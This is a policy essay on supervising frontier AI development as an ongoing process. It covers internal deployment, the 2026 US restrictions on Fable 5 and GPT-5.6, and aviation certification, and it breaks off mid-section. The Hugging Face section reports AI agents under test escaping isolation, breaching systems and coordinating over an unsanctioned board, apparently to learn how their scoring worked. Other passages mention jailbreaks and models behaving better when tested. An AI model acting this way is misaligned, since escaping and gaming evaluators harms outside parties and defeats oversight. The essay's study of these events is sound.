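# Regulating AI development as a continuous process

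## How frontier models are developed, and where release falls in the process

Most proposals to license advanced AI have the government decide once, when a company is about to release a finished model to the public. Process regulation instead sets rules that apply at all times to how the company develops, tests, secures and uses its models. Which approach makes more sense depends largely on how companies now build these systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best-known frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

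### From pretraining to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text comes out when a given text goes in. To train a model is to adjust those numbers. The work starts with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, cut into tokens (words or short pieces of words), and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token really came next. Leading models in early 2025 learned from around 15 trillion tokens, by the estimate in Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Researchers follow progress by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss falls so regularly as data and compute grow that a developer can roughly forecast the quality of a model before paying for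 it. (Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running AI. The usual units are floating-point operations, or FLOP, and hours of chip use.)

That regularity suited governments too. If capability comes from one huge, predictable training run, officials can watch for that run, so several laws use training compute as a criterion for whom they cover. Caputo argued that this approach was starting to fail, because returns from pretraining seemed to be shrinking while developers found gains elsewhere. He was right about the gains elsewhere but early about pretraining, since Anthropic still had a new pretraining run scheduled for November 2026.

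Much of the training after pretraining is reinforcement learning. A pretrained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer sets it tasks, has a grader score each attempt, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person who picks the better of two answers, another AI model, or an automatic test, such as checking whether a program runs and gives the right output. Automatic tests matter most for long tasks with many steps, because nobody has to read the attempts. A developer can stop this stage, add new tasks and start again from the same base model as often as it likes.

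Engineers save copies of the weights throughout training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that staff can test, branch off from or use while training continues. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, to help develop it. In the announcement, quoted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, the company said its team used early versions to improve the training of later ones, and used Codex to debug the training run for the release.

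Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it. Much of the literature applies the term only to models that no one outside the company can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead include any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Their definition is better for a regulator because, under the narrower one, a model stops counting on the day it is released, even if it is still writing the training code for its successor.

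This stage can last months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June, according to the blog Tech Trenches in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's own staff did not wait. In March the company polled 130 of its research employees on how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of its use of Claude (the family of models to which Mythos belongs), a chart of code output marks internal access to the model and its release as two separate events. More models followed out of public view. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It identified three unreleased models whose training had ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October, as The Indian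 Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Release comes after all of this, when the developer gives outsiders access, sometimes starting with a few chosen customers. It is an unusual step because it changes who can use the model, and how many people can, but need not change the model itself.

The product also keeps changing after release. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and take requests over the internet, so they can retrain the model behind a product name, add a smaller variant, rewrite its standing instructions or tighten the filters that block misuse without customers having to install anything. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up this control, because outsiders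 can then modify the model as they please and nobody can recall it.

Anthropic now times one of its own precautions from the end of training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. He also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can see the relevant dates, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. Both objections are fair, but they concern how to verify the waiting period rather than when it should start.

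### What changes without retraining

A model with the same weights can do quite different things depending on the software around it, the instructions it receives and how much computing time it may use.

Tools are programs that the model can operate, such as a web search, a file system, or a terminal in which it can run code, read the error and try again. A model that uses tools to work through a task with many steps is called an agent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, isolated the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Without access to the cluster, the same weights could only have produced a list of guesses for the engineer to try. According to Anthropic's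 records, code output per engineer across the company stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. The models also improved over those months, so the records cannot separate the effect of running code from that of better models.

Instructions are text that the model receives before the user's request. They can assign a role, forbid a subject, give worked examples or set a method, such as writing a plan first and checking each step against it. They can also divide a job among many copies of the model and have one copy review the others' work.

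Inference compute is the computing work spent on running a model, as opposed to training it. More of it lets the model produce more text before settling on an answer. The model can reason at length, notice a mistake and go back, or make many attempts and keep the best. Charnock and colleagues note that inference compute can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest, so they want developers to disclose how much of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models.

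A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, tools, instructions and computing budget. If an evaluator finds in April that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, that finding covers only the combination tested in April.

### AI systems that do AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test other AI systems. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic says it has not reached that point but is handing more of the work to AI systems every few months, and it has published many figures on this.

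As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. In September the company offered a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It put that share at 26 percent for August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent for February.

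These are self-reported numbers, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. Its experiments are more informative, since the company describes what was tried:

- Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
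- Agents took on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance could range from a floor, set by the weak supervisor alone, to a ceiling, set by the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, over 800 cumulative hours and for roughly $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.
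- For 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic asked its models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for that of April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred, this is no fair contest between the two, only a way to compare models over time.

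Claude is very good at pursuing a goal that somebody else has set, but less good at choosing one. The evidence on whether this division of labour speeds up development as a whole changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rulebook, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute or other inputs. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version stated this with less confidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private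 central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

On 5 November, METR reported its own finding that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged more broadly that the pace had doubled for tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI. This result depends on including internal models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend.

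It is unclear how far the estimate can be trusted. METR had unusual access and reached its own conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Employees' impressions of their own productivity are a poor guide to the company's overall speedup. Those with the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, while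 the company as a whole seems to have gone about twice as fast.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic changed its position. It stated in an amended prospectus, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner rightly sees no contradiction, because the earlier statement was about a model and the later one was about the company. A regulator that examined only the released model would have seen only the more reassuring statement.

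### Kinds of approval and kinds of rule

People debating supervision often use four terms loosely. A licence is permission that someone must hold before doing something, and that the authority can suspend or withdraw. Certification is a formal finding that a particular thing, such as a design, a factory or a management system, meets a stated standard. In an inspection, officials visit, with or without notice, to see what is happening that day. An audit is a systematic check of a firm's records and procedures against a standard or the firm's own claims, often carried out by a private company.

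Hyperdimensional argues that if a law required Walmart to publish its income but nobody audited the figure, the disclosure would be worth little. Audits of American companies work because private auditors check the books against accounting standards that a private body writes and a federal regulator oversees.

Under release approval, a developer may not offer a model to outsiders until an authority agrees. This approval is a licence tied to a product and a date. A government could instead license the company or the training run.

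Rules also differ in what they require. Some prescribe a technique, such as keeping model weights on a certain kind of hardware. These rules are easy to check but soon become outdated. Others set a result, such as a maximum rate at which testers can get past a model's safeguards, and let developers choose the method. These rules need a measurement that everyone accepts, and none exists yet for many of the worst risks of AI. A third kind requires firms to study their own risks, write a plan to manage them, follow the plan and revise it. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and it suits fields in which firms know far more than officials.

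American state laws on frontier AI are mostly management-based. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document their assessments of catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and any measures they take against it, but let the developers choose the safeguards. Hyperdimensional defends this approach, arguing that nobody knows the right standards and that officials who tried to write them would probably make matters worse. This is a strong argument against prescribing techniques in a field where techniques last a few months. It doesn't address the other weakness the newsletter identifies, which is that neither law includes a way to verify proactively that developers follow their own plans.

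Each of these instruments applies to something specific, such as a product to certify, a site to inspect or a procedure to audit. In frontier AI the obvious choice is the model, but a model is already in use before its release and has changed a few weeks later. A regulator therefore has to decide what to supervise when the product keeps changing.

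## Why approval at release misses much of the risk

Many proposals for release approval borrow from the regulation of medicines. At a congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and several other proposals would license models similarly. The comparison is worth taking seriously because drug approval makes companies produce evidence they would not otherwise produce.

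### What a veto gets out of a company

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains how approval regulation works, using the term for any regime in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator that only asks for tests has little influence over how well a firm does them. If the firm cannot sell without good results, it runs more experiments than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods closely. Most of the cost comes from those experiments rather than the agency's decision, and the regulator can watch them as they happen.

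Drug companies also want a good reputation with the agency because they expect to need its approval again. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so a firm's profits depend on future approvals. Frontier developers would have at least as much reason to cooperate with a regulator. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, points out in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. The power to delay a release by a month would therefore give a regulator strong leverage over them.

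For misuse by outsiders, a check at release also comes at a sensible time, just before they get access.

Drug regulation also involves more than a single decision. Firms need the FDA's permission before they test a new drug on people, and after approval the agency can demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market. These later powers are weaker in practice, because a company has less reason to finish studies quickly once its drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

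### What approval assumes

Drug approval depends on conditions that took most of a century to develop. The list in Carpenter and Ezell comes down to four:

- The regulator can say what the product is. A drug is a molecule, and every patient who takes it takes the same one.
- The regulator can measure the risk. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, and trials are usually large enough to estimate how often a drug causes it.
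- The regulator can see the work. Firms register new drugs before trials, outside scientists help to design and analyse those trials, and insurers want to see a product on a recognised list before they pay for it.
- The regulator can enforce its rules. It knows who the firms are, there are few enough of them to manage, and the medical professions and drug enforcement agencies help to keep unapproved products out.

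AI products are hard to define. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. An authority that approved "the model" would have approved both. Outsiders can also change the product by training it further or building it into other software, and Carpenter and Ezell see no clear point at which the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. A drug regulator can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but incident reports on one version of an AI system may not apply to the next.

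Frequent small changes leave the regulator with two bad options. If every change needs approval, developers will have to wait for permission to fix a filter, and officials will spend their time on trivia. If small changes need no approval, a developer can move far from the approved product in steps that are each too small to count, and current statutes do not fully prevent this. Ordinary changes raise this dilemma. When Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July after a three-week ban, the change Anthropic described was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped one particular way around the safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. AI regulators have no settled way to decide whether such a change makes a new product, as drug regulators do for changes to a drug.

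Measuring the risks is harder still. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish harms that experts can list but cannot assign probabilities to from harms that nobody has imagined yet, and AI seems to involve both. The usual test is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but it can only cover what the testers think to try. Similarly, the financial stress tests that regulators ran before 2008 did not include a severe enough housing downturn. There is also some concern that training may teach advanced models to behave better during tests than in use.

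Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after launch, the government restricted the model because of a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic disputed that the weakness mattered. The testing had produced a great deal of evidence but no agreement on how much risk was too much.

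Frontier developers are few and well known, and their largest training runs use so much computing power that data center operators can notice them. The work around those runs is less visible. Developers document their tests inconsistently and have commercial reasons to share little, so a regulator may not know which models exist, let alone which tests a company ran but did not report. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with banking, where American agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022 and regulators receive hundreds of figures on each institution every quarter.

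Enforcement is the condition that frontier AI meets best, at least for domestic companies that keep their weights on their own servers. Anthropic took both models offline the day it received the government's order. A regulator has much less power over foreign developers, weights that people have already downloaded, or models that their makers never announce.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them from the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s and did not require proof that a drug works until 1962. AI regulators could learn in the same gradual way, but this would be a poor plan if society can't easily recover from the first serious accident. Most of Carpenter and Ezell's doubts are about whether a regulator could make a good decision at the point of release, but events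 in 2026 showed that much can also go wrong before then.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models, with reduced safeguards. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the environment that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also reached other outside systems. The model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest flagship at the time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal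 research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI to establish what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, according to a METR figure cited in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Six days is short for an investigation of this size, but OpenAI seems to have held back little. METR states that, apart from cases it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important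 to METR's conclusions. These terms were much better than those on which METR later reported on Anthropic.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. As an outside company, Hugging Face had no way of knowing the prototype existed, and a release authority would not have known either, because OpenAI had no product to submit. Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents in 2026.

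### Risks that stay inside the company

Leicht had identified this gap in general terms in *AI Is Not A Product*. He argues that product rules do not cover models that a company uses internally, although losing control of such models is one of the dangers that worry him most. The incident supports him on this point.

The rest of Leicht's case is uneven. He complains that product regulation counts harms and ignores benefits. That fairly describes liability law, but drug regulators routinely approve medicines with serious side effects because the benefits are larger. He also argues that autonomous agents break the link between a tool and the person responsible for it, but at OpenAI that link was short because the company built the agents and ran them itself. His comparison with smartphones is more useful. If phones have damaged teenagers' mental health, as many people suspect, the harm came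 from the spread of many devices and apps together, and no decision about a single launch could have prevented it. Leicht would rather aim policy at the inputs, which are companies, computing power and data, and he accepts that this lets through some smaller harms that product rules might stop.

Internal models also create risks unrelated to accidents in testing. They help build their successors, and they are worth stealing. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials tempts few thieves. An unreleased model, however, works as well for a thief as for its developer.

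A release gate might make this worse. If approval is slow and internal use requires none, a company has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer and use it for research. Lost sales give it a reason to release sooner, and there is no evidence yet that approval rules have delayed releases in this way. Still, a regulator would be foolish to make release the only burdensome step when internal use is becoming so valuable.

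Some risks depend more on the company than on its models. OpenAI could have given the prototype to a regulator for a month of tests, and the regulator would still have learned little about how the company responds to trouble. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the behavior behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several further signs before the breach. The company concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security, but it was surely also a failure to follow up. With stronger isolation and staff who acted on what they saw in May, the same model might have harmed nobody.

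Leicht's other main worry is that a developer will feel forced by a commercial or geopolitical race to launch something unsafe and accept the penalty. Problems like these are one reason to write rules for companies instead of models, as Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed.

### The American approvals of June 2026

The United States came close to a system of release approval in June 2026, without passing a law. This was a sharp change in policy for the Trump administration, which on its first day in office had scrapped a requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government.

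In May, the press reported that the White House was considering reviews of new models. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that the companies under review should not help to design it. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), did not meet her objections. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

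In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this was testing without a veto. Ten days later the administration used a veto without any required tests.

#### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). This was the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

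Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so nobody could check the reasoning behind it. The trigger turned out to be the report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models, and all of them could reproduce the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A company's tests in its own defense deserve some suspicion, but Anthropic named the models and the result, so other people could check them.

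The government allowed a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is odd because the president had just disclaimed any requirement for approval.

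#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but limited access to a small group of partners, about 20 at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked for the limit and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) includes a milder description from the company, in which it shares names and the government gives feedback.

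OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary. Tom's Hardware cites unnamed sources who say Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. If they are right, the arrangement was voluntary only in form. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

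#### The government's reasons and its critics

The administration had a real problem. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials wanted to test new models before wide release and keep such abilities away from criminals and hostile states. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls referred to "diversion risks", the danger that a model's capabilities reach the wrong hands. Limiting the number of customers is a crude but reasonable response to that danger while safeguards are still being tested. The intervention also led Anthropic to train a better classifier, which the government examined.

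Ball accepts that the security concerns are legitimate, and says he warned of them when he worked in the White House. His main complaint in Hyperdimensional is that nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval. He suspects that even the officials in charge, few of whom had experience with frontier AI, did not know. With no standard to apply, he argues, they would always say no. He also thinks restrictions would slow safety work, because developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use their models. And he fears that a few already powerful organizations, including the government, would keep the best AI to themselves. The essay opens by noting that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

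He was too pessimistic about the answer, since Commerce cleared Fable 5 within days of the essay, but he was right about the missing criteria. The benchmark in the June order was classified, and on the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that governments still had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear the government could favor some companies and shut out others, given the lack of published criteria or any appeal. One of them, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime".

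Secret criteria also remove the main advantage of approval, which is that it gives companies a reason to produce evidence of safety. A drug company runs expensive trials because it knows what kind of evidence will count. A developer that has to guess will do whatever seems most likely to satisfy the official it is dealing with. Anthropic has said that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis. Even a company with an obvious interest in lighter regulation may prefer a law to secret criteria.

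#### What happened to internal use

The June measures barely restricted internal use. The executive order let developers ask whether a model still under development counted as covered, but set no conditions on what they did with it in the meantime. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 applied to customers. Only the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted use inside a developer, because they covered Anthropic's foreign employees. These controls limited access by nationality. As Anthropic described them, they did not stop American staff from using either model for research, and they contained no rules about isolation or monitoring.

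In late June, the government was vetting GPT-5.6's customers because of the harm the model could do to other people's computers. In the week beginning 7 July, eleven days after the preview began, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They were driven mainly by another model of similar scale that had no customers, so customer vetting did not apply to it.

### Moving the gate earlier

Supporters of approval can answer that it should be required earlier. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need permission for some activities long before release, such as a large training run, certain modifications after pretraining, or the operation of a data center that trains and stores regulated models. Drug law offers a precedent, since a firm needs permission before it gives an experimental drug to a single patient. Requiring approval earlier would deal with several of the problems above.

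A rule requiring approval before a company used a model internally would have covered OpenAI's prototype, even though the company never meant to sell it. The regulator would examine a model before the model spent months writing code for its successor, and companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by delaying release. There would also be a working model to test, so companies could provide evidence in exchange for permission, much as drug makers do.

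But the company would have to test the model first, and the Hugging Face attack happened during tests. More demanding tests of dangerous abilities could make such accidents more likely unless the regulator also set rules for running the tests, including how companies isolate the models and who watches the logs. It is also unclear when internal use begins. Staff already work with checkpoints during training, so the regulator would have to pick one, and it might be out of date by the time it was approved. If a regulator had taken 30 days to review each of the three models that Anthropic finished between July and October 2026, and had allowed no use in the meantime, it would have delayed a large part of the company's research. Allowing use during the review would defeat much of the purpose of requiring approval before internal use.

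A gate before training covers everything that follows, including theft and accidents in evaluation, and large training runs are hard to hide. But the model does not exist yet, and nobody can tell from a forecast of its loss whether the finished model will be able to break into a company's network. A gate on large pretraining runs would also miss abilities that come from later reinforcement learning or better tools.

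Unclear criteria would also do more damage before training than at release. A refusal at release delays sales of a model that the company can still improve, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a refusal before training stops the project because of a guess about what it would have produced. Officials who could not state their standard for an existing model would find it even harder to state one for a model that nobody has built.

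Officials could still ask useful questions before training starts, such as whether the company can protect its weights from theft, whether its test environments are secure, what its engineers do when an agent behaves strangely, and whether anyone has the authority to stop a run. Good answers would be more useful than most forecasts of what the model will be able to do. But these answers are about the company and can stop being true a month after training begins, so an official who grants permission based on them will need to check again.

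## Aviation: approving the design, the factory and the operator

Aviation regulators check the same companies repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it, each aircraft that leaves the factory, and the airline that flies it. People who want AI models certified like aircraft usually think only of the design approval. Recent failures at Boeing have tested most of this system. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 because of a flaw in the approved design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX because workers had left out four bolts that the approved design required.

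### The approvals, step by step

Federal regulations separate design approvals, production approvals and airworthiness certificates, as eCFR's *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* makes clear. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal rules.)

A type certificate approves a design. The manufacturer submits drawings, calculations and the results of ground and flight tests. Under the rules in GPO (2014), the FAA must find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other features provide an equivalent level of safety where it does not. The agency must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. To change an approved design, a manufacturer can apply to amend the certificate instead of starting again. The FAA can suspend or revoke a type certificate, and it can reopen questions about designs already in service. For example, a special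 rule at the start of eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* required certificate holders to evaluate how well their fuel tank systems tolerate faults.

A production certificate approves a factory's way of working. The applicant must show that it has a quality system, a written set of procedures for tasks such as controlling documents, handling faulty parts and auditing its own work. The system must ensure that every aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. Under GPO (2013), the company must submit a manual describing the system for the FAA's approval, and must get approval again before it moves a factory. One manager must have authority over all production and serve as the FAA's main contact, according to CustomsMobile, which hosts an unofficial copy of the regulations. Under GPO (2014), the FAA may inspect the quality system, buildings, technical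 data and finished aircraft, as well as tests at suppliers. Agency staff evaluate applicants using an internal order, FAA's *Production Approval Procedures* (2025), and then audit the factory every year. If the company stops complying, the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate.

An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft. According to the FAA (2026), it confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing it is the last stage of production. An FAA inspector can issue the certificate, and so can the manufacturer's own employees if the agency has authorized them to act on its behalf, an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA can withdraw an aircraft's certificate or the manufacturer's power to issue certificates.

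The FAA issues airworthiness directives for faults that turn up later. These are binding orders to operators to inspect, repair or change every aircraft of a type, and an aircraft that doesn't comply may not fly. On 6 January 2024, the day after the panel blew out, an emergency directive grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s until their operators had inspected the same part. Each inspection took around four to eight hours, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Operators had finished all but four aircraft by the end of the month and found the bolts in place on every one they inspected, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

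Airlines need their own operating certificate, which the FAA can also suspend or revoke, and they must run a safety management system (SMS). Under an SMS, a company finds hazards, judges the risks, puts controls in place and checks that they work, supported by a written policy and staff training. A rule in force since May 2024 extended the requirement to charter and air tour operators and to manufacturers such as Boeing, which has until 2027 to comply. The SMS requirement is a form of management-based regulation, like California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it is backed by inspectors who can visit a company and check whether it follows its written procedures.

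### A changed design: the 737 MAX

Boeing's first 737 received its type certificate in 1967. In 2017, the FAA approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to that certificate, so Boeing did not have to certify a whole new aircraft. This also suited airlines, because their 737 pilots could move to the MAX with little extra training as long as it handled like the older models.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the air was too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on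 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The FAA had approved MCAS as a modest addition to a familiar aircraft. During development, Boeing extended it to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal stabilizer on the tail about four times as far in a single activation. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of this change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the technical checking, so few people at the agency could see how the separate pieces fitted together. The crews of both flights faced a much more powerful system than the one regulators thought they had reviewed.

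The FAA's continuing oversight did not prevent the second crash either. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for stopping the nose-down movement. The directive did not require changes to the software or ground the aircraft. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. It also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of poor production quality.

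### A badly built aircraft: the door plug

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage when an airline doesn't need an emergency exit there. On the 737-9 it measures about 29 by 59 inches, and four bolts keep it from sliding upward out of its fittings. Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, delivered this one with the bolts installed. At Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, somebody opened the plug, which required removing the bolts, so that workers could repair faulty rivets beside it.

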